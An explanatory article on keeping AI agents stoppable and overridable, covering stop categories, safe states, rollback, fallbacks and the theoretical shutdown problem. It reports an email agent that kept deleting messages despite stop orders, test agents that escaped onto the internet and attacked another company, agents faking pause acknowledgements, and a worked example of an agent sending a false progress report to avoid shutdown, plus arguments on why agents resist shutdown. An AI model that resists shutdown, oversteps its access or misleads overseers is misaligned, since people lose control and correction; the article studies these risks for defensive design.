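# Guaranteeing human shutdown and override of AI systems

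## What stopping an AI system involves

Human shutdown and override means keeping people able to interrupt a running AI system, end its operation, or replace one of its decisions with their own. This ability matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision and with access to email, files, payment accounts or machinery. A chatbot's user can decide what to do with a wrong answer, but an agent may act on its own error, for example by sending money, before anyone has seen it. Operators therefore need to know before they start an agent that they will be able to stop it.

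Several different interventions go under the name of switching an AI system off:

- A stop is any interruption of the system's operation that a human orders, from a brief pause to permanent shutdown.
- A pause is a stop that keeps the system's state, so that the work can resume where it broke off.
- A shutdown is a stop that ends operation until someone deliberately starts the system again.
- An override replaces or reverses one particular output or action while the system keeps running.

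An accountant overrides an invoice-paying AI agent when she cancels one of its payments. If she suspects that its other payments are wrong too, she needs to stop the agent.

### The parts of a deployed agent

NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The model is the trained network, a large set of numbers called weights that a computer uses to calculate an output for each input. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model. The scaffolding, or agent program, is ordinary software. It contains the tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching a mailbox or running a command on a computer, and the credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that let it use accounts. It usually also keeps some memory in files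 that last from one session to the next. The model and the agent program often run on different machines with different owners.

The agent works in a loop. The program gathers the instructions, the conversation so far and any new data into one long text and sends it to the model. The model returns more text, which may include a request in a fixed format, for example to find all messages older than a certain date. The program reads the request, runs the search with its own credentials, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The loop ends when the model returns an output with no request in it, or when something from outside breaks it.

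In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) explains that text in which a model refuses its own shutdown has no effect until a program executes it. That program is conventional software, so an operator can stop it whatever the model produces, by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. But a program with broad permissions will also execute requests that tamper with the program itself or with the shutdown switch, so Perez adds that a stop has to rely on controls the agent cannot alter or get around.

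Each measure for stopping an AI system acts on only one part of it. Killing the program ends the agent's loop, but it doesn't recall emails the agent has sent or cancel jobs it has scheduled with other services. Revoking a credential locks the agent out of one account, but it can keep working in the others. Cutting the power to a server doesn't affect copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere.

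### An agent that went on deleting

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to tidy her email. The program ran on a Mac mini desktop computer, and she gave it orders by chat message from her phone. She asked it to look through another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, it began deleting messages in bulk. She asked what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. It kept issuing deletion commands until she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

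The first failure was that the agent lost Yue's instruction to wait for approval. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the agent program compresses the older text into a summary. As Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains, this compaction loses detail. Yue's test inbox had been too small to trigger compaction, but her real inbox was large enough, and the summary left out the instruction.

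Yue's stop messages failed even though OpenClaw had a working stop command. The program compared each incoming message with a short list of phrases, and the word "stop" sent by itself aborted the run. Yue tried several variations but never that word on its own, as PC Gamer (2026) noticed. The next release, version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026), added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list. The release notes do not mention Yue, but the wording and timing make a connection likely. By October, the project's help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, listed all three of her orders as triggers.

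OpenClaw's *Command queue*, a page from some months after the incident, describes how the program handles a message that matches no phrase on the list. By default, the program holds the message until the tool calls already under way finish, then adds it to the text for the next call to the model. Under this setting, even a perfectly obedient model could not react until the current batch of deletions had finished. It is unclear which setting Yue's copy used. Her orders may have reached the model and failed to change its output, or they may still have been waiting in a queue.

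Either way, they did not act on the program. A stop instruction in a chat is added to the text from which the model computes its next output. Here, that text held a four-word order alongside a long task and the contents of many emails. Models often comply with such instructions, but nothing ensures that they will. Killing the process worked regardless of what the model output. It did not change the model, and the same weights could have produced more deletion commands, but no program was left on the Mac mini to carry them out.

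The story is based on Yue's posts and screenshots, and reports differ on the damage. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says a huge chunk of her email was deleted, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete it. The explanation of the mechanism does not depend on which report is right, because OpenClaw's own documentation describes the two routes.

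### The conditions of a guarantee

Yue had a stop that would have worked had she known the phrase, and another that worked once she reached the machine. Neither is much of a guarantee. Between a person's decision to stop a system and the end of its operation lies a chain of people, signals, software and hardware, the stop path, and a guarantee is a claim about the whole of it. The claim holds if all of the following do:

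1. The order can be given. Someone who sees the trouble, or someone whom that person can reach in time, has both the means and the authority to start the stop.
2. The order reaches every part: the agent program, any processes it has started, any other agents it has set to work, and the jobs it has left with outside services.
3. The stop works when components fail. A dead phone, a lost connection or a crashed server does not leave the system running with nobody in control of it.
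4. The system does not work against the stop, whether by disabling the mechanism, by moving its work elsewhere or by misleading the people who decide.
5. The result is a safe state, a condition in which the system and whatever depends on it can be left without further harm.
6. The stop holds until a deliberate reset, the act that lifts it and makes a restart possible without itself restarting anything.
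7. People can check all this, beforehand by testing and afterwards from records.

Some of these conditions seem obvious, but real programs can fail to meet them. OpenClaw's help page tells users to end background processes by asking the agent to kill them. That part of the order then goes back through the model, so the second condition depends on the fourth. The sixth is easy to break by accident because server software commonly restarts any process that dies. This is a sensible precaution against crashes, but it also undoes a kill command within seconds.

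The conditions also explain why experts can seem to disagree about whether an AI off-switch exists. In Hall's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, calls the AI counterpart of a factory's master switch "more of an aspiration than a reality". Vermeer is describing a company that controls the servers and knows what is running on them, so it meets the first two conditions with almost no extra effort. He considers a global cutoff nearly impossible.

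Lawmakers have so far required only some of these conditions. The European Union's AI Act requires that a human overseer of a high-risk system be able to interrupt it so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state", which covers the fifth condition and part of the first. Perez finds that the Act does not specify who may order the stop, on what evidence, or when operation may resume.

### Two opposite errors

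People can fail to stop a system when they should, or stop it when they shouldn't. Perez illustrates both problems with the escalator's red button, which is about the simplest stop mechanism there is. Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the button. He died ten days later. Washington's transit authority once chose not to advertise its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled someone.

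The Washington case shows the two errors trading against each other, and the reason is general. Whoever decides on a stop, human or automatic monitor, has imperfect evidence. Suppose the evidence boils down to a score *s*, and the rule is to stop when *s* exceeds a threshold *t*. The probability of a missed stop is then P(*s* ≤ *t* | danger), and that of a needless stop is P(*s* > *t* | no danger). Lowering *t* makes the first smaller and the second larger. Where to set the threshold depends on what each error costs. If a missed stop costs *M*, a needless one costs *N*, and the probability of danger is *p*, stopping has the lower expected cost when

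*pM* > (1 − *p*)*N*, that is, when *p* > *N* / (*N* + *M*).

If missing a real danger is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above one per cent. A needless stop wastes a minute for an agent sorting email, so a low threshold does little harm there, but stopping an agent that balances a power grid may cause a blackout.

OpenClaw's phrase list is a threshold of this kind. The program requires the whole message to match a listed phrase exactly, because people also use the word "stop" in ordinary instructions, and an agent asked to stop a newsletter subscription should not abort its work. This prevents needless stops, but it is also why the program treated Yue's messages as conversation. The longer list catches more real stop orders, but a user who writes "do not do that" about a detail now ends the whole run.

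Letting more people order a shutdown has the same double effect. Perez describes a case in which a stranger only had to change his display name to match the owner's to get an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges.

Better monitoring eases the trade-off by improving the evidence, so that both errors can become less frequent. A narrower stop also eases it, because it does less harm if it is a mistake, which justifies stopping sooner. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, point out that cutting power to one chip is very different from cutting it to a data centre, and that broader measures do more collateral damage. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its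 users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone until the end of the month, while disputing that there had been good reason to act.

Perez had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he retained. This doesn't show whether failing to stop a system is more common than stopping one needlessly, because a database of harms will seldom include needless stops. The finding is consistent with Vermeer's remark in Hall's article that companies have incentives not to use a kill switch even where building one is easy, since a shutdown carries operational and competitive costs.

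### Where the question comes from

Methods for stopping machines are much older than AI. In 1893 the US Congress required railways to fit continuous brakes, which let the engineer control the speed of the whole train. The international standard for emergency stops on machinery requires a stop function that a person can start with a single action and that overrides all other functions. Related standards classify stops by how and when the power goes off. Refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. In all these cases, the machinery does nothing to prevent the stop.

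In 2015, researchers began to study corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown and to leave the means for them intact, because artificial agents might lack it. The central difficulty, called the shutdown problem, is that an agent pursuing almost any goal has some reason to keep running. For a decade this was mostly a theoretical concern.

Stopping AI systems became a public issue in 2026. In July, some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test found a way to communicate with one another and escaped onto the open internet. About 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were, and four days later OpenAI discovered that they were its own. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act the same month, and in September Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark raised the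 idea of mandatory kill switches for AI systems. Several of the people Hall interviewed doubted that it was right to speak of a single "kill switch". Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School preferred "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop a system, isolate it, or let it degrade safely.

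## Kinds of stop and the safe state

Machine builders have long worked with several kinds of stop. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories by what happens to the power that drives the moving parts. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2018), the British edition, defines them as follows:

- Category 0 removes the power immediately. This is an uncontrolled stop.
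- Category 1 is a controlled stop. The machine uses its power to come to rest and then loses it.
- Category 2 is a controlled stop after which the power stays on.

According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may swing off its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path as it slows down. A slower stop is sometimes safer. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024) gives the example of a cold mill, which holds sheet metal under high tension. Cutting the power leaves the tension in the sheet, which may then break, whereas a controlled stop lowers the tension gradually. For a fire, the same article recommends category 0.

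Category 2 suits short interruptions. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes the use of Category 2 with robots as a monitored standstill. When a worker steps into the robot's area, the robot halts with its power on. If sensors then detect any movement in the area, they trigger an immediate stop. Once the worker has left, the robot may resume by itself.

### What an emergency stop has to do

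An emergency stop must belong to category 0 or 1. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), an earlier edition of the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, leaves the choice between the two to a risk assessment of the machine. Category 2 is unsuitable because it relies on the controls to keep the machine still, and in an emergency the controls may have failed. IEC 60204-1 allows an exception where cutting the power would create a new danger, provided that something monitors the standstill and cuts the power if the machine moves.

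The current edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) requires the single action that starts an emergency stop to take priority in every operating mode. The stop must not disable other protections, such as fire suppression, and it stays in effect until someone resets it by hand. OpenClaw's default was nearly the opposite of the priority rule, because it held chat messages until running tool calls finished.

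ISO also requires emergency stops to be designed so that the person at the button does not have to consider the effects of pressing it. Engineers therefore have to consider them beforehand. If a machine can stop safely only through a certain sequence of steps, the button has to start the whole sequence. The standard does not cover machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, so it does not require one on every machine.

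### An agent halfway through a job

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to refund a $20 overcharge to each of 10,000 customers and move their records to a new database. For each customer, the agent copies the record, asks a payment provider to refund the $20, and sends an email confirming the refund. The old records stay in place until the end. When the agent has finished with 4,999 customers, a supervisor notices that some refunds are going to the wrong accounts and orders a stop. The agent has just copied customer 5,000's record and requested the refund, but the provider hasn't replied.

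Killing the agent's process is the closest equivalent of a category 0 stop. No new requests go out, but nobody at the company knows whether customer 5,000 has been refunded. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a missing reply can mean that the request failed, that it succeeded, or that it is still on its way. The process also loses whatever it had not saved to disk. If someone runs the job again from the start, 4,999 customers get a second refund, at a cost of $99,980.

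In a category 1 stop, the program finishes or undoes the current step and then exits. To finish, it waits for the provider's reply, records it and sends the email. To undo, it deletes the new copy of the record and tries to cancel the refund. Finishing may send one more payment to the wrong account. Undoing works only if the provider accepts the cancellation. If it works, the company knows exactly where the job stopped.

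A category 2 stop suspends the agent with its state intact, including its conversation, its place in the list and its credentials. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, requires a paused agent to hold or cancel queued operations, save its state, report that it has paused, and wait for explicit permission to resume. An agent fails the test if it runs one more queued operation before pausing, or if it acknowledges the pause but keeps calling tools. Because an acknowledgement is therefore poor evidence of a pause, it would be safer to copy the robot's monitored standstill and have a separate program watch the suspended agent and kill it at the first tool call.

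The comparison with machines is inexact in several places. A machine without power can't drive its moving parts, but an agent acts mostly through systems that belong to other companies. Zhu and colleagues note that no local program can guarantee the cancellation of a request that a remote service has accepted unless the service offers a way to cancel it. Revoking the payment credential may be a better equivalent of a category 0 stop. ISO counts declutching as category 0 because the motor no longer drives the dangerous part, even if the motor is still turning. Similarly, a model whose agent program has lost its credentials can go on producing requests, but they have no effect.

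Controlled stops also differ between machines and AI agents. Engineers can calculate how long a conveyor takes to slow down, but an agent's "current step" has no natural length. It could mean one refund, one customer or all 5,001 that remain. If the model decides where the step ends, the stop depends on the model's judgement at a time when people have begun to doubt that judgement. It is better for the agent program to define the step and for other software to enforce a time limit. Server software commonly stops a process this way, by signalling it to exit and killing it if it is still running some seconds later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop.

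A paused agent's information also goes out of date. When a robot restarts, its workpiece is usually where it left it. But while the agent is paused, customers may change their bank details or the supervisor may correct some refunds by hand, and the agent's saved state won't include these changes.

### How much a stop covers

Stops also differ in scope. ISO 13850 calls the section of machinery that a given button controls its span of control. This can be part of a machine, a whole machine or a group of them, and iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a catalogue summary of the standard, adds that people must be able to identify the span at the button itself. AI systems offer a wider range of scopes:

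| Scope | The stop in the example | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| One action | The program blocks the refund to customer 5,000 | The agent moves on to customer 5,001 |
| One tool | The company revokes the payment credential | The agent still copies records and may send emails confirming refunds that nobody received |
| One user | The company suspends the employee who started the job | Agents that other employees started |
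| One instance | The supervisor kills this agent's process | A second instance working through another list |
| A whole service | The provider of the model switches it off for everyone | Payments and emails already under way |
| A training run | The developer halts the training of the next model | The agent, which runs on a finished model |
| All copies | Everyone who holds the weights deletes or disables them | Any copy that nobody has found, and payments already under way |

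A narrow stop usually does less collateral damage, but it can cause other problems, as the row for one tool shows. The agent's steps depend on one another, so blocking one makes the next one wrong. A supervisor who revokes the payment credential should also stop the emails.

ISO defines the span as a *predetermined* section of the machinery. Operators of AI services can likewise use a narrow stop only if someone has divided the system into the right sections beforehand. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June 2026, a narrower stop would have required a division by nationality, which did not exist.

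Training runs are often the easiest to pause. Developers save the model's weights at intervals, so a halted run loses only the computation since the last save. That holds as long as the model isn't acting on outside systems while it trains.

### Repairing what a stop leaves behind

Software engineers have three main tools for cleaning up after an interruption, and none of them covers the whole example.

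A database transaction groups several changes so that either all or none take effect. If the process terminates while copying a customer's record, the database discards the partial copy. The transaction doesn't protect changes outside the database, because the company can't include the payment provider's accounts in it.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state, from which it can resume without starting over. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that returning to a checkpoint restores the agent's memory but does not undo an email or a booking. If the last checkpoint was saved just after customer 4,900, the restored agent has no record of the next 99 customers and will pay them again. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label on each refund request that lets the provider recognise and ignore a repeat. Zhu and colleagues warn that such keys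 expire, after which a retry may pay twice. Asking the provider whether a refund exists is not always reliable either, since its records may lag or the original request may arrive after it has answered.

A compensating action is a new action that offsets an old one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces the idea to sagas, a technique that breaks a long transaction into small ones and gives each a compensating operation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires every operation *o* to have an inverse *o*⁻¹ that restores the outside world to its earlier condition. If the agent has carried out *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃, the program runs *o*₃⁻¹, then *o*₂⁻¹, then *o*₁⁻¹.

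When the agent has refunded a customer by mistake, *o*₁ is the copied record, *o*₂ the refund and *o*₃ the email. Deleting the copy is a true inverse if nobody has changed it since. If another agent has entered a new address there, deleting the copy loses the address. Taking back the refund is at best a partial inverse, because the customer may have spent the money or closed the account. The email has no inverse, and the company can only send another one to apologise. The five-plane architecture sorts actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last kind, which no later action can offset.

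Delaying irreversible actions helps more than compensating for them. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds an agent's outward-facing actions in an outbox until it has validated the whole task. The company could have its agent place refunds and emails in such an outbox and release them in batches of 100 after a check. A stop before the release would then leave at most 100 customers with a copied record and no refund, and no money from that batch would have gone to the wrong place. However, customers would wait longer, especially with larger batches.

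Mohammadi and colleagues tested a similar design. Their system held back all 500 emails that it should not have sent and released all 500 valid ones. In a harder test, they made 30 per cent of tool calls fail during simulated retail tasks. Agents using the system completed 17 of 30 tasks (57 per cent) cleanly, while most rival methods completed 7 per cent or fewer. Replaying from a checkpoint completed 16 of 30, but it does not stop an email from going out too early. The harder test used technical faults rather than stops ordered by people, though both can interrupt an agent between a request and its reply. The results also depend on people having classified every tool correctly and on every call passing through the system.

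When the system aborts a task, it marks each effect as clean, leaked or unresolved and reports the last two to the operator. The supervisor in the example needs a list like this because someone has to deal with customer 5,000. The Singapore Consensus assigns this job to whoever controls the environment where the agent runs, which may be the company that deployed it, the platform provider or both.

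Leaving the clean-up to the model would be risky. Zhu and colleagues had two language models recover from interrupted tasks while a separate program blocked unsafe actions. Working only from the available evidence, the models reached a certifiable completion in 9 of 58 trials. When a planning program recommended each next action, they did so in 30. The planner alone certified 28 of 37 separate simulated cases, even though it had a model of every way the services might behave. Some interruptions may leave a question that cannot be settled from the available evidence.

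*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### The safe state

Whether a stop leaves things in a safe state, where no further harm will follow, depends on the surroundings as much as on the agent. If the company's website already reads from the new database when the supervisor kills the process, half the customers can't log in, and they stay locked out for as long as the agent stays off. If the website still reads from the old database, every customer can still log in after the same stop, and the staff can sort out the refunds the next morning.

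Chemical plants are the standard example of a system that people can't simply switch off. A running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and Perez explains that stopping it abruptly may cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. If the whole plant loses power, for instance, the cooling pumps may stop while the reaction goes on producing heat. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order. They might cut off the raw materials first and keep the cooling running until the reaction has died down.

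The designers fix this order in advance and back it with several layers of protection. First, an operator responds to an alarm. If that is not enough, an automatic system of sensors and valves brings the plant to its defined safe state, with relief valves and physical containment as backup. US law requires written procedures for emergency shutdown and assigns the task to qualified operators. Even when a court halts work at a dangerous workplace, the law lets the operation stop "in a safe and orderly manner."

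Perez compares this to stopping an agent, which leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent. A clean stop has to close each of these in the right order. The supervisor would first block new refunds, then cancel scheduled jobs, then wait for outstanding replies. If she revoked every credential at the start, nobody could ask the provider about customer 5,000. But if she suspects the agent itself, she can't let it keep working credentials while it cleans up. A separate recovery program with its own credentials solves this, but someone has to build it before the emergency.

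The plant's engineers know which temperatures and pressures count as safe. For an AI agent, someone has to write down which conditions count as safe for each use. In the example, the safe state might require that the website can find every customer's record, that no refund request is still open, and that the staff have a list of unresolved cases. The EU's AI Act doesn't define "safe state", and no general definition could go into this much detail.

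### Keeping a fallback ready

In some uses, switching the AI off is dangerous. A hospital may rely on an AI service to check drug doses, or a grid operator may use one to balance supply and demand. Even if the service shuts down cleanly, with no request left open, patients or households can suffer because nobody is doing its work.

Perez describes a scenario in which an agent that allocates energy diverts power to its own computation, shutting down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't immediately restore the water, because the plants need days to recover, and the population has no other supply. Although the agent is hypothetical, the dependence on desalination is real. In September 2026, a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

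Perez therefore wants the law to prepare for what happens after a stop, including with fallbacks that do not depend on AI. Another version of the proposal falls back on an older, weaker model that people trust more. If a developer learned that its newest model was unsafe, it would send customers' requests to the previous model, with instructions adapted to that model, while a hospital using the model would call in extra pharmacists to check the results. The developer and the hospital would both have rehearsed the switch. Hospitals already keep backup generators for a similar reason.

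A fallback also lowers the probability of danger at which it makes sense to stop. That threshold is *N* / (*N* + *M*), where *N* is the harm from a needless stop, which a fallback reduces, and *M* is the harm from leaving a dangerous system running. If shutting down the hospital's service needlessly is as harmful as leaving a dangerous one running, the staff should wait until danger is more likely than not. If a fallback cuts *N* to a twentieth of that, the threshold drops from 50 per cent to just under 5, and they can act on a well-founded suspicion.

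These benefits take money and effort to maintain. The developer has to keep an old model in working order and enough computing capacity free to run it at short notice. The hospital has to test the switch regularly, which disrupts ordinary work, and it gets worse results while the fallback is running. An older model from the same developer may also share the fault that made the new one unsafe. Having pharmacists do the work by hand avoids that problem, but only if the hospital still employs enough of them and they stay in practice. The cost of keeping them probably grows over time, because much of the financial case for the AI service may be that it needs fewer pharmacists.

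The developer pays for idle fallback capacity, but patients bear most of the harm if there is none. This is the main argument for making fallbacks compulsory in critical uses, but it is weak for low-stakes ones such as a tutoring service, whose users can wait until it comes back.

### Override as a separate power

If the supervisor had cancelled a single wrong refund, that would have been an override, not a stop. The Singapore Consensus lists pausing, redirecting, stopping and reversing an agent's actions as things operators must be able to do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also treats overriding an output separately from interrupting the system.

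Being able to override an agent's decisions doesn't make up for being unable to stop it. If the agent issues a refund every two seconds and the supervisor needs a minute to check and reverse one, it issues another thirty in that time. It may also pay the reversed refund again unless she corrects its list, which still shows that the customer is owed $20.

People who can stop a system also need to be able to override it, because stopping it does not reverse its decisions. If the agent has wrongly refused a refund, shutting it down leaves the refusal in place until a person with access to the payment system decides otherwise. A doctor who disagrees with the dosing service about one patient needs to be able to prescribe a different dose immediately, without switching off the service for the whole hospital. ISO wants the person at an emergency button to be able to press it without weighing the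 effects, whereas an override requires a judgement by someone who understands the case.

Overriding an agent mid-task is harder than reversing a finished decision, because the agent has to drop part of its plan and keep the rest. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who changes her request while a coding agent is working. The server has to revoke the old plan's authority so that output queued under it no longer reaches her, but it should keep what the model has already processed about her code.

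Models don't reliably make this adjustment by themselves. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests six models on web tasks in which the user adds to, revises or withdraws part of a request partway through. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. So if the supervisor tells her agent halfway through to refund only the customers overcharged in March, the agent program should also block all other refunds.

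## Whether the system itself will accept a stop

The supervisor who stopped the refund agent could assume it would not resist, as an engineer can with a conveyor. That assumption is no longer safe once an agent can foresee a shutdown and has some way to avoid it. Decision theorists and computer scientists who study the shutdown problem ask whether anyone can design an agent that does useful work and still accepts a stop. They use "preferences" to mean what an agent would choose, whether or not it has feelings about shutdown.

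### Why an agent might resist

The argument for resistance dates from 2008, when Stephen Omohundro listed self-preservation among the subgoals that almost any goal gives an agent. Stuart Russell's short version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't assume a survival instinct. As Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, explain, a rational agent avoids shutdown simply because it can't achieve its objective afterwards. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

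1. The agent chooses actions that it predicts will serve some goal.
2. Staying on serves that goal better than shutting down.
3. The agent can foresee a shutdown and do something to make it less likely.
4. Nothing else that affects its choices outweighs what it gains by staying on.

It is debatable whether current AI systems pursue goals in the sense of premise 1. A developer can write a goal into a language model's prompt, but Conitzer (2026) notes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that the prompt is only one influence on the output. Still, the argument requires only an agent that mostly picks actions that lead to finishing its task, and developers train agents to do that.

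Russell wrote that premise 2 holds for "more or less any definite objective", which leaves room for exceptions. An agent might have the goal of shutting down. More commonly, it has several goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that if one of those goals is to respect people's wishes, staying on may help with the task and still be the worse choice overall. Even if self-preservation helps with most goals, whether most agents will seek it depends on which goals they have and how much weight they give each one.

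Premise 3 depends on what the agent knows and can do. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that does not know people could shut it down and could not prevent it. An agent with email and a cloud account, however, might copy itself to another server or persuade its supervisor not to shut it down. Operators can do most about this premise, because they decide which accounts and tools the agent gets.

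Premise 4 also fails for some agents. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the argument holds for an agent that treats its goal as settled and human intervention as interference, like a power cut. If the agent instead treats the intervention as a sign that it has misunderstood the goal, accepting the stop may serve the goal better than resisting.

So the argument shows that competence alone doesn't make an agent accept a stop, not that every agent will resist. Tests since 2025 have found resistance in some models and settings but not in others. Developers therefore have to build acceptance in, and to do that they need to define it.

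### What acceptance involves

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets requirements for an agent that go beyond obeying a shutdown order. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It also preserves people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

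To study this mathematically, they reduce it to a shutdown button and an agent that maximises a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. The function should meet five requirements:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands as well.
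- Otherwise it pursues its ordinary task.

The obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the reward is hard to set. Suppose the refund agent expects 10 points if it keeps working and *c* points if it shuts down on command, and there is an even chance that the supervisor will press the button. The agent can cut that chance to 10 per cent by writing her a reassuring but false progress report, which takes 1 point off its score for working. If it doesn't try to influence her, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* points. If it writes the false report, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, which is more whenever *c* is below 7.75. If it can also write an alarming report that raises the chance to 90 per cent, again taking 1 point off its score for working, it gains by doing so whenever *c* is above 10.25.

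The agent leaves the button alone if the reward is between those values. The range narrows as manipulation loses the agent fewer points, and at a loss of 0.1 points it runs only from 9.775 to 10.025. The range also shifts with the agent's prospects. If they improve from 10 points to 20, a reward that was in the range becomes too low, and the agent has a reason to resist shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove the general result. They consider too high a reward potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach the button might deliberately cause harm to make people press it.

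### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley works on a narrower problem. His agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. It doesn't have to repair the button, let people change its design, or make sure that its successors obey, so a solution would fall short of corrigibility. But his theorems cover more kinds of agent than Soares and colleagues' theorems do, because they don't assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

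The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing or try to cause it, where the choice affects only the probability that someone presses it. If the agent prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing. If it prefers what would happen after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. The theorem assumes six things about the agent:

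- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- Shifting probability between things to which it is indifferent makes no difference to it.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It is indifferent to the act of manipulating the button and cares only about the results.

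Under these conditions, preventing the pressing just shifts probability towards the outcome the agent prefers.

An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but the second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have one. It adds the assumption of completeness, which means that the agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them, so that any slight improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run, which ends in an early shutdown, or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in a short run to 2 in a long one, and 3 in a long run to 3 in a short one. It can therefore lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36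 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and in the other 30 it has a reason to influence the button.

Manipulating the button takes time and computing power, which might deter the agent. The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the button. Suppose an agent would rather find 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first, and has no preference between shutting down at the start of a period and finding nothing in that period before shutting down. It will then give up 50 facts in the first period to prevent a shutdown in the second and find 101 facts there. Designers can't simply make the agent impatient, because most useful work requires some patience.

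People can be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if it violates at least one condition of these theorems. Thornley examines each condition and finds none that developers could clearly train a useful agent to violate and whose violation would clearly help.

Thornley has two doubts about the natural approach of training the agent to dislike manipulating the shutdown button. First, if developers penalise the agent for blocking the button, it may learn to avoid only the methods they penalised, and still create a decoy button or make threats. Second, the aversion may be too weak, so that it holds throughout training but gives way when the agent finds a much bigger opportunity in real use.

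### Whether an order changes the agent's preferences

Thorstad restates the shutdown problem with three changes. He replaces the button with a request to shut down, which people can make by any means. He ties the problem to particular circumstances, since different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different situations. He also drops the rule against causing shutdown, because it might be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if it is about to do great harm. He is mainly concerned with circumstances in which an agent's actions would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. He argues that existing arguments don't establish, without substantial further assumptions, that it is difficult to design a competent agent that would shut down on request in those circumstances.

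He illustrates his reply to Thornley's first theorem with his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. His request changes the dog's preference. For an AI agent, a request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on would be dangerous. An agent that gives weight to people's wishes won't be indifferent between defying an order and obeying it, so it violates the last of the theorem's six conditions.

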